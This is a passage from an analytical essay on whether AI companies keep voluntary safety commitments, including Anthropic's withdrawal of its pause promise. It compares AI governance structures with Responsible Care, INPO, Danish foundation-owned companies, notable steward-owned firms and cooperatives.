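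Another decision from the same week makes the founders' role clearer. Parallax's anonymous blog post *The Trust* points out that on 24 February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short, an important safety commitment. The company had the same owners, directors and trustees for both decisions. Its structure allowed it to keep one position at great expense and change another, and in both cases it did what its leaders thought best.

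The founders' share would make another refusal like this one safer for them, because public investors could not outvote them. It would protect them equally if they accepted the government's terms. Acceptance would test what the Pentagon dispute did not, namely whether the trust's directors would turn down a large contract that the founders wanted to sign, and whether the founders and employees would let that decision stand.

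## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Anthropic's two decisions of February 2026 could support either side of the argument about voluntary commitments, but researchers have also scored larger groups of AI companies. Older industries that tried to regulate themselves provide useful evidence too, especially where the law required companies to publish figures on the harm they caused.

### Scoring the White House commitments

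The fullest study of whether AI companies keep voluntary commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments from July 2023 onwards. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models, or limits access to model weights to staff who need it. A company passed a test if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and test. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

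The average company passed 53% of the tests. OpenAI did best, passing 25 of 30 (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which did not sign until July 2024, passed four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, had the six highest scores.

Companies scored highest on helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92%. Half of them make no models that generate images or sound and passed most of these tests automatically, but the eight that do still averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 23%. The paper gives Palantir full marks for this in one place and none in another, and the average falls to 17% if Palantir gets none. Every company described what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Only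 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government.

A company can fail a test without having broken its commitment, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Companies also have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, so the low score on security may reflect secrecy as much as neglect. The scoring was generous in other places. For example, Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

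The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. A company that would have rewarded people for reporting flaws anyway earned the same point as one that started doing so because of its commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell what changed.

### The AI Safety Index

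A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades companies on their safety practices, whether or not they promised them. Seven experts assessed nine developers in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The grades depend heavily on the judges, because each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute published only averages. It has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Four of the nine companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models'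 weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls.

The index contains evidence of at least one clearly broken promise. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, promising to publish a safety framework before the French summit in February 2025. More than a year after that deadline, Z.ai had still not published one, and the experts were urging Mistral to publish a full one. Governments and other signatories could complain, but the commitments gave them no power to impose a penalty.

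xAI signed too, and it has published a framework. However, the experts found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. A company can therefore keep its promise to publish thresholds without letting them affect what it sells.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, before and after

A company can also withdraw a commitment before breaking it. In the first version of its safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.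 Since February 2026, Anthropic has recommended similar standards to the industry, but it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

According to GovAI, the 2023 version of the old promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The new promises below apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research.

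| If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready and... | Policy from October 2024 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| no competitor is close to a similar model | Pause | Delay until they are ready or the lead has gone |
| every competitor at that level has contained the risk | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| a competitor is going ahead without equivalent safeguards | Pause, or lower its own requirements | No promise to delay |

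Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in the last case, but that is where a promise to pause would hurt it most.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Governments had been slow to act, and some of the strongest safeguards would probably need their help or other companies' cooperation. It had also found the thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was clearly low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

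Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for it for about a year and that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. One possible distortion, according to GovAI, was that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

GovAI's researchers had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they concluded that it is better for a company to admit the limits of a promise than to leave in place one it will not follow. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also concedes much of the case against voluntary commitments, because the promise was meant to hold when pausing became expensive and even sympathetic observers did not expect that it would.

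Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic says the situation it feared has not yet arisen, so strictly, it withdrew its pause promise before the promise fell due. A study that counted only breaches would record none for that promise.

Only Anthropic's directors could have blocked the change, and those chosen by the trust did not yet form a majority. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that in 2025, when a journalist asked about an earlier change, an Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy at any time, saying that updates needed the board's approval and consultation with the trust.

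That earlier change, in March 2025, dropped a commitment to define the tests for each danger level before reaching the level below. Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that someone trying to build a weapon was more likely to get round a model's filters than to steal the model. That may well be right, but the company weakened the standard in the same month that it first applied it.

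Other parts of the policy did change what Anthropic built. The company says it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons to meet its own standard, and did so at a reasonable cost. It kept those protections when it dropped the promise to pause. The commitment seems to have worked while the safeguards were affordable, but that is weak evidence about what a company will do when safety requires a pause.

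The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some companies now make such pledges depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a clause on adjusting to rivals. The institute wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its internal Safety Advisory Group, although the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can still halt a release. At Google DeepMind, the experts could not tell who could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

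### What happened when chemical companies promised to improve

In 1989, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join, in response to the industry's declining reputation. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The programme included more than 100 management practices, but it let each company choose its own targets for reducing pollution.

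Members reported their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check it. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether this was enough in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using reports that factories had to send to the US Environmental Protection Agency about their releases of toxic chemicals. The study covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

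King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a little arsenic may do more harm than a lot of alcohol. They based the weights on how much a company could spill before it had to take emergency action. The limit was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from plants of each size and line of business, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate. This let them compare a large fertiliser factory with others of its size instead of with a small paint manufacturer.

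Companies with dirtier plants than their competitors were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Once the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The industry cut toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace as before.

King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme made its members worse. When they compared companies with themselves over time, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, though few companies joined or left, so this test had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme also covered worker safety and emergency planning, which the study did not measure. The results do show that membership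 brought no visible extra reduction in toxic emissions.

The most likely explanation is that companies benefited from membership itself, because they could point to Responsible Care when campaigners or regulators complained, whether or not they had done much to follow it. This was most useful to companies with something to hide, and it made careful and careless members look alike to outsiders.

King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care by its members' emissions because the law required every large plant, member or not, to report them. AI researchers cannot yet repeat this test because no comparable data cover the harm caused by AI models. Wang and colleagues instead scored companies on what they published about their conduct. A similar study of the chemical industry might have scored Responsible Care members highly, since they had all adopted its codes and filed annual reports.

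In 2002, an industry representative replied to the research by saying that Responsible Care had since modernised its management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. He adds that effective programmes usually have impartial checks and some outside force to discipline members, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

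### Why nuclear operators did better

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, US nuclear power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's reactors. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

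INPO monitors operating data and sends teams to inspect each plant. INPO's James Ellis attributes its success partly to numerical grades, follow-up, pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates. The assessments are confidential, but chief executives learn how their competitors have done. Insurers use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. The commentator Devanney thinks a US plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

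A year after Three Mile Island, US reactors were running about 60% of the time. By 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Camacho cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because government inspectors were watching the same plants, and because every operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals.

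Claims Journal attributes INPO's success to the involvement of top executives and tough private reviews, and plays down penalties. King and Lenox think INPO worked because a government regulator backed it. INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The two explanations are compatible, because a chief executive has more reason to worry about a bad grade from competitors if it could also raise the company's insurance bill or bring in the regulator.

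| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI companies' pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company reports on itself | Teams from INPO inspect every plant | Mostly the company, with some outside testing |
| What a poor performer risks | Offers of help; expulsion in theory | Pressure from other executives, dearer insurance, action by the regulator | Bad publicity, unless a law applies |
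| Who bears the cost of an accident | The company, though all share the bad reputation | Operators share part of the cost | Mainly the company and the people harmed |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by regulation | Strong |

Nuclear operators effectively insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents, as Devanney explains. This shared liability gave them an unusual interest in each other's safety. Suppose Lantern, the invented AI developer, and four rivals had to split the cost of any accident equally. A $10 billion accident at a careless rival would cost Lantern $2 billion, so Lantern would want that rival inspected. But the careless rival would also pay only $2 billion, which would weaken its reason to be careful. Shared liability therefore needs good inspections as well.

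Safety also saves nuclear operators money. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to Jeff Place of INPO. An AI developer may gain in the same way by fixing errors that affect its customers, but much less by guarding against catastrophic misuse. AI developers also compete for the same customers, which makes them less willing to show each other how their systems work.

INPO is finding it harder to recruit new companies. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactor designs has joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. These companies did not experience the Three Mile Island accident, and most have never built a reactor. A voluntary body for AI would face the same difficulty whenever a new developer caught up with the leaders, unless insurers,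 customers or the law made membership worthwhile.

### Did special structures help?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the most unusual structures among the leading developers, took the top two places in the White House study. Their lead was small, so the result gives only limited support to structural governance. The other four members of the Frontier Model Forum (Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) are ordinary listed corporations. If structure made no difference and the six members were ranked at random, OpenAI and Anthropic would still take the top two places one time in 15.

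OpenAI and Anthropic's lead also depended on two criteria that no other company met. Each had agreed to let a US government institute test its models, and each had tested for every kind of risk on the White House's list. Without those two criteria, OpenAI and Google tie on 23 out of 28, and Anthropic and Microsoft tie on 22. Both criteria cover important safety work, so the difference may be real. But the two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all scores, so a two-point gap is hard to rely on.

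The timing also weakens the structural explanation. The study's evidence ended in December 2024, more than a year before directors chosen by Anthropic's trust became a majority of its board, so trustee control of the board cannot explain why Anthropic published so much about its testing.

The AI Safety Index puts Anthropic further ahead. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66, against 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where a B is worth 3. But governance is one of the six areas the experts grade, so the overall score is not an independent test of whether governance improves conduct. Anthropic got a B for governance and no other company got more than a C, according to the Future of Life Institute.

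The retreat from pause pledges is more informative because it involved a decision that could cost the companies money. OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures did not prevent them from weakening their pledges, and Google DeepMind and Meta, which have ordinary corporate owners, weakened theirs too.

Anthropic's structure may still have affected later changes to the policy. On 29 April 2026, 15 days after announcing that directors chosen by its trust had become a majority of the board, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The timing could be a coincidence, and Anthropic may have planned the change earlier. It has since revised the policy twice more without restoring the promise to pause.

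Even a larger gap between the two groups would be hard to interpret. Founders who worry about AI risk are more likely to choose an unusual structure, and also more likely to write detailed safety policies and hire people who take them seriously. Their companies might have kept the same promises even if they had ordinary shareholders. These companies also tend to promise more, which gives them more chances to fail than a developer that promises almost nothing.

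A better comparison would follow one company through a change of structure. OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 comes closest, but its models became much more powerful soon afterwards and California's safety law took effect within three months. If OpenAI now kept its promises more often, researchers would struggle to tell whether the new structure, the law or greater public attention was the cause.

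## How foundation-owned companies have fared over decades

AI developers with unusual structures are too few and too young to show what those structures do over a generation. But Denmark has hundreds of companies owned by industrial foundations, some of them more than a century old. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen established the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and it has controlled the brewery since 1882. *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?* (Thomsen, 2026) reports that foundation-owned companies employ just over 6% of Denmark's workers and account for more than 30% of its business research and development.

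Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has led much of the research on these companies. He advises some caution in reading it, because academics have written more than a hundred times as much about other kinds of owner. Foundations also funded a good deal of the research. Nine of them, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped fund the project behind the main Danish study. The published article omitted this funding, which Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) later disclosed in *Corrigendum*. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also endowed Thomsen's professorship, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Center for Enterprise Foundations*. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' independence, and German studies have found similar results on debt, but more research by people without such ties would be useful.

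### What the main study found

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 other limited companies. They identified the 394 from Denmark's official register of industrial foundations, leaving out financial firms and very small companies, and had data on them for each year from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, against 38 for companies in general, so the researchers repeated their tests on large companies alone. They also compared foundation-owned companies separately with family firms, defined as companies in which a family held at least 5%.

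The first two columns below give simple averages. The last two allow for differences in size, profitability, industry and year.

| | Foundation-owned | Others | Adjusted gap with all others | Adjusted gap with family firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% | 11 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Closed or merged away | 1.5% | 2.8% | Odds about a third lower | No clear difference |
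| Managers leaving per company each year | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 fewer | 0.03 fewer (weak evidence) |
| Index of long-term behaviour (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.01 higher | 0.01 higher |

The clearest difference between foundation-owned companies and others is in debt. Equity is the part of a company's assets that its owners have financed, so a company with more of it can lose more money before it fails. Figures on manager departures need to be adjusted for the number of managers, because foundation-owned companies have more managers who could leave.

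The index combines nine accounting measures of investment, employment and financing, and foundation-owned companies did better mainly on financing. Large foundation-owned companies scored slightly lower on investment than other large companies. Corporate Rebels, a management website, attributes to Copenhagen researchers the claim that foundation-owned companies invest more in innovation. The study gives little support to that claim, although its measure of research spending was crude, recording only whether a company reported any. A few very large firms, such as Novo Nordisk, probably account for much of Denmark's 30% figure.

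In Thomsen's summary, Danish foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as comparable firms or slightly more so, while German results are mixed. Foundation-owned companies' sales often grow more slowly. A study of Germany, Austria and Switzerland found slower growth in sales but not in employment, and attributed this to caution about debt and large acquisitions. The profits are better than conventional theory predicts, but *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) warns that a well-controlled comparison is difficult in Denmark, because in several industries the foundation-owned companies are much larger than any investor-owned one.

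### Where the claim about surviving forty years comes from

Advocates of steward-ownership often say that steward-owned companies are six times as likely as others to survive for forty years. Impact Terms repeats the figure without naming a study, and Corporate Rebels credits it to Copenhagen Business School. The most likely source is *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Børsting, Kuhn and colleagues, 2018), an unpublished draft of the main study. It estimates that 60% of foundation-owned companies survive past the age of forty, compared with 10% of other companies.

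The published article, by the same four researchers, puts the share of foundation-owned companies that reach age forty at 30%, which makes them three times as likely as other companies to do so, rather than six. The draft has a later cover date than the article but is probably older, because its newest references are from 2014. Copenhagen Business School's press announcement, *Industrial foundations live forever*, gives 60% and 10% as the proportions that reach fifty, rather than forty. It also quotes Thomsen as saying that industrial foundations live "five times longer" than other types of company.

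The forty-year survival estimates come from about a decade of data on companies of many different ages. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard technique, combines the data by taking the share of companies at each age that survive to the next and multiplying these shares together. A group that loses 3% of its members every year will have about 30% left after forty years, while one that loses 5.6% a year will have about 10% left. A threefold difference in survival at age forty can therefore come from a yearly risk that is less than twice as high.

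The researchers counted a company as surviving unless it went bankrupt, closed, or merged into another company. Foundations rarely sell their companies, and some of their charters forbid it, so foundation-owned companies would last longer on this measure even if they were no better run. The measure also does not show whether a surviving company still served its founder's purpose.

### What else could produce the result

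A foundation usually receives a company that has already succeeded. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that a typical founder might hand over the shares about thirty years after starting the business. Companies that fail before then never become foundation-owned, so their failures are counted among those of ordinary companies.

This could greatly inflate the apparent benefit of foundation ownership. Suppose 1,000 ordinary companies start up, 250 survive to age 32 and 100 to age 40, which is close to the draft's estimates for companies with other owners. If foundations took over some of the 250 at random and changed nothing, 40% of the foundation-owned companies would reach age 40, compared with 10% of all the companies that started, so foundation ownership would appear to quadruple the chance of survival.

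To test whether early failures explain the gap, the researchers looked only at companies that had reached age thirty. By age sixty, 80% of the ordinary companies had gone, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This makes it less likely that early failures explain the whole gap, but it does not rule that out, because some foundations take over companies older than thirty. The study also included only foundation-owned companies that existed in 2003, so it misses any that had failed under a foundation before then. Børsting and colleagues proposed a better test, which would measure survival from the year the foundation took control and compare each company with others of the same age.

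Founders also choose which companies to give away. A founder with a solid business and little debt has more reason to set up a foundation than one whose company needs rescuing. Thomsen and colleagues think it very likely that such selection affects their results, and say that separating cause from effect would take a different research design. In the draft, they paired each foundation-owned company with a similar one. The difference in debt remained, but most of the differences in ownership stability were no longer statistically significant. They were sceptical of the pairs because Denmark is too small to offer many good matches within an industry.

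Tax probably affected both groups. Denmark and Sweden used to tax private fortunes heavily, so founders who set up foundations did so partly to avoid tax. Thomsen says far fewer Danish owners have chosen foundations since those taxes fell. A family that kept its company might have had to sell shares or take cash out of the business to pay inheritance tax, which would make family firms look fragile by comparison. The main study does not separate this effect from the effect of foundation ownership.

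The adjusted figures in the table compare companies within the same industry, and the gap in closures remains except against family firms. The survival curves aren't adjusted for industry, so the threefold figure is weaker evidence than the adjusted odds.

Research on employees comes closer to isolating the effect of ownership. *Foundation ownership, reputation, and labour* (Børsting and Thomsen, 2017) found that foundation-owned companies pay more and keep their staff longer. Thomsen also describes a 2026 study of Denmark's 2002 parental leave reform, which found that employees of foundation-owned companies increased their leave by 1.3 to 2 weeks more than employees of similar family firms. Because the reform applied to both groups at once, the companies' earlier health is a less likely explanation for the difference. However, people who want long leave may prefer to work for foundation-owned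 companies.

### Whether foundation boards watch their managers

If stewards have no reason to monitor managers, as critics argue, managers should keep their jobs even when their companies lose money. In the main study, managers of foundation-owned companies were less likely to leave in normal times, but this difference disappeared after a loss-making year. They were then more likely to leave than managers of family firms, perhaps because relatives find it hard to dismiss each other. The data do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, but they are inconsistent with boards ignoring bad results.

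Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies tend to perform better when the foundation's board is more distant from the company. They compared foundation-owned companies with each other, 110 of them in the 2018 version, which avoids the problem of comparing them with companies that have other owners. Pay is unlikely to explain the better results, because foundation directors receive fixed fees, and those whose foundations control listed companies earn about a third as much as a listed company's own directors.

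They suggest that directors who keep their distance may be harder for managers to win over, or may identify more strongly with the founder who entrusted the company to them. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from the data. If it is the second, the design would be harder to copy, because a charter can keep executives off a foundation's board but cannot make directors feel loyal to a founder they never met.

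A Danish foundation's purpose is often to look after the company it owns, so a board that catches waste and poor management is doing most of what the foundation exists to do. Børsting and colleagues cite a study of 119 foundation charters in which 68% included the company's interests as a goal. Under its charter, the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint manufacturer, must secure the company's future first and support charitable causes with what remains.

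There is less evidence on wider purposes. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about 8 points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings reward published policies as well as results, so they are only a rough guide to what a company does when pursuing its purpose costs money. The histories of individual companies are better evidence of that, though three famous ones cannot show what usually happens.

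### Carl Zeiss: a detailed statute and two German states

Ernst Abbe, the physicist whose research made Zeiss microscopes famous, set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation after his partner Carl Zeiss died. According to the Purpose Foundation's German handbook, Abbe decided against a cooperative because a constantly changing group of people would control it, and against a stock corporation because short-term profit would come first. He bought out Zeiss's heirs and gave the whole company to the foundation.

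Abbe's rules covered pay and working conditions as well as ownership. Workers were entitled to sickness and pension insurance, paid holidays and an eight-hour day, which did not become German law until 1918. No salary could exceed twelve times the lowest pay of anyone with two years' service. These rules were specific enough for workers to know when the company had broken them.

The foundation could not protect the company or its principles from the state. During the Second World War, Zeiss made military equipment and used forced labour. In 1948 the authorities in Soviet-occupied Germany seized its works in Jena. The US army had taken managers and scientists west, where they rebuilt the business. For decades the two rival companies fought over the Zeiss name. They reunited after the fall of the Berlin Wall.

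The Carl Zeiss Foundation ran the Zeiss and Schott businesses directly until 2004, when it changed its statute. It now owns them as separate corporations, which has made them easier to manage and finance. It still cannot sell them, and its share of the profits still supports science. The ownership rule has lasted for more than a century, partly because the foundation could revise how it applied the rule.

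### Novo Nordisk: stewards who replaced the board

Foundations have owned Novo Nordisk and its predecessors since the 1920s, when two rival Danish companies began making insulin. The companies and their foundations merged in 1989. The Novo Nordisk Foundation must provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and it also supports scientific and humanitarian work. Its investment company managed assets worth 1,114 billion kroner (€149 billion) at the end of 2023, according to Feldthusen's *Enterprise Foundations in Denmark since 1876*.

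The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77% of the votes. It used those votes in 2025, after the company lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs and its share price collapsed. The chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, had to leave in May. Triodos Bank reports that his successor wanted Novo to "think more like Amazon". The company announced about 9,000 job cuts in September. In October the foundation and the company's board disagreed over how many directors to replace. The chair and six other directors left, and shareholders elected the foundation's choices in November.

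The stewards removed most of a large company's independent directors within weeks to make the company more competitive, much as impatient shareholders might have done. Triodos cites the case as evidence that market pressure also affects steward-owned companies. The case does not show that the foundation betrayed its purpose, which includes keeping the company stable, or that it would give up sales for the sake of patients' health.

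The company's new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, already chaired the foundation and had been the company's chief executive until 2016. He knew the business well, but his appointment reduced the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen associate with better results. If his strategy fails, he will lead the foundation board that has to judge it.

### Hershey: an attempted sale that might have served the purpose

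The chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave control of his company to a trust that supports a school for children in need. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they might sell the company, because nearly all the school's wealth depended on one business. Hershey's share price rose by about a quarter, and the chewing gum company Wrigley later offered about $12.5 billion.

Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared job losses, and employees and former pupils campaigned against the sale. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block it temporarily. In September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject Wrigley's offer, and most of them soon lost their seats. Pennsylvania then passed a law requiring trustees in this position to consider the effect of a sale on the community.

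The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick later estimated that Fisher's intervention had cost the trust about $850 million. They inferred this from movements in the share price, which can overstate what a sale would have raised. Even so, the trustees had a serious argument that selling the company would help the children, whom the trust legally existed to serve. The company, the town and the school had prospered together for so long that few people had needed to ask whose interests should come first.

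Hershey is therefore a better example of a public official enforcing something other than the written purpose than of stewards giving in to greed, since none of the trustees would have received the money. An attorney general's power to stop harmful sales can also be used to stop useful ones, and an elected official has reason to listen to local voters.

### Why the United States has so few

American industrial foundations were common until 1969, when Congress limited how much of a company a private foundation could own. Congress was worried that wealthy families were using foundations to avoid tax while keeping control of their companies. A foundation and its insiders together can generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting shares. If a donor gives the foundation more, it usually has five years to sell the excess. The tax for keeping the excess shares starts at 10% of their value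 and can rise to 200%, which is too much to treat as a routine expense. The Hershey trust is an exception, for reasons specific to its case.

In 2018 Congress created an exception, largely for Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. A private foundation may now own a business if it meets several conditions:

- The foundation holds all the voting shares and did not buy them.
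- The company pays all its net operating income to the foundation, apart from a reasonable reserve for the needs of the business.
- Major donors and their relatives do not work for the company or sit on its board.
- Most of the foundation's directors are neither directors nor officers of the company, nor relatives of a major donor.

These rules suit a founder who has died or retired. The founders of Lantern, the invented AI developer, could not give it to a private foundation and go on running it. Lantern could keep a reserve, but the rest of its income would have to go to charity, so it would struggle to offer investors a return. Anthropic's trust is not a charitable foundation, and the OpenAI Foundation avoids the 1969 limit because it counts as a public charity. The OpenAI Foundation's control of OpenAI therefore depends partly on keeping that tax status.

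### What carries over to a young AI company

The Danish results come mostly from companies that already had a profitable business when a foundation took over. Thomsen and colleagues say that foundation ownership doesn't suit every company and requires enough equity and cash flow to fund much of a company's growth internally. Thomsen calls limited access to equity the main weakness of foundation ownership. Slow growth may be sensible for a brewery, but an AI developer that grows slowly can lose its researchers and customers within a year or two.

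In other respects, frontier AI looks well suited to foundation ownership. Thomsen and colleagues expect it to work best where research is slow or equipment is expensive, and AI needs both research and expensive equipment. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* adds the condition that the company must not be short of capital.

Selling shares with few votes can help to meet that condition. A.P. Møller's foundation has 51.45% of the votes in the shipping group Maersk with 41.5% of the shares, according to Feldthusen. Suppose a foundation owned all of Lantern, worth $10 billion, through shares with ten votes each, and Lantern sold new shares with one vote each at the same price. The foundation would keep its majority of the votes until outsiders owned about 91% of the company, by which time Lantern would have raised $100 billion. Denmark's example shows that investors will sometimes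 accept such terms from a company with a long record of profits, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept them from one that is still losing money.

Danish founders typically gave up their companies late in life, whereas AI founders have adopted unusual structures while still running the business and owning shares in it. The stewards of AI companies therefore have to stand up to a living founder who knows more than they do. Denmark also supervises its foundations under a law written for them, and Thomsen believes no other country has such a law.

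Danish industrial foundations and AI developers differ most in their purpose. A Danish foundation whose company is still operating independently after eighty years has usually done what its founder asked. An AI developer could survive just as long and still fail at its purpose if its models caused serious harm. To prevent that harm, its stewards might have to withdraw a profitable model, let a rival overtake the company or even close the company. A duty to preserve the company, which has served Danish founders well, would give those stewards a reason to refuse.

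## How cooperatives and trust-owned organisations have fared

A Danish foundation can preserve a company for a century partly because nobody can vote to break it up and share out the money, whereas the members of a cooperative sometimes can. Millions of British building society members gained that power in 1986, and many used it. Cooperatives can also fail commercially, or survive while their members gradually lose control.

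### Do cooperatives last longer?

Headline survival figures favour cooperatives. The trade body Co-operatives UK reports that 82% of new cooperatives survive for five years, against 39% of all British companies. Fabre and Loose's *Well-being at work* puts the French rates at 76% for worker cooperatives and 61% for all companies. Monteiro and Stewart's *Scale Scope and Survival* found that about three-quarters of cooperatives survived for ten years, compared with less than 40% of capitalist firms.

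Raw comparisons like these are hard to interpret because cooperatives and ordinary companies start out differently. One person with very little money can set up a company, while a cooperative usually needs several founders who have agreed on a plan. That requirement alone may weed out some of the weakest ideas.

Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, used Uruguayan social security records on 29,125 firms that started between 1997 and 2009, of which 223 were worker-managed. By the end of the period, 40% of the worker-managed firms had closed, against 53% of the others. But very small firms close more often, and 84% of the ordinary firms began with fewer than six workers, while Uruguayan law requires at least six members to start a worker cooperative. Worker-managed firms also pay less payroll tax.

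Burdín therefore left out the smallest firms and adjusted for differences in tax, industry, starting size and wages. At any given age, worker-managed firms were still 29% less likely to close than ordinary firms. At that rate, if half of ordinary firms lasted ten years, about 61% of worker-managed firms would. The advantage came from services, and Burdín found no clear difference in manufacturing or transport.

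Burdín suggests that worker-owned firms survive longer because their employment is steadier. Mirabel (2025), in *Entry resources and the survival of worker‐owned firms*, points instead to the resources firms start with. Mirabel followed six cohorts of French companies and found that most of the survival advantage disappeared when worker-owned firms were matched with ordinary ones that had similar initial capital, size and founders. The advantage remained in industries that need little capital or specialised knowledge, whereas AI development typically needs a lot of both.

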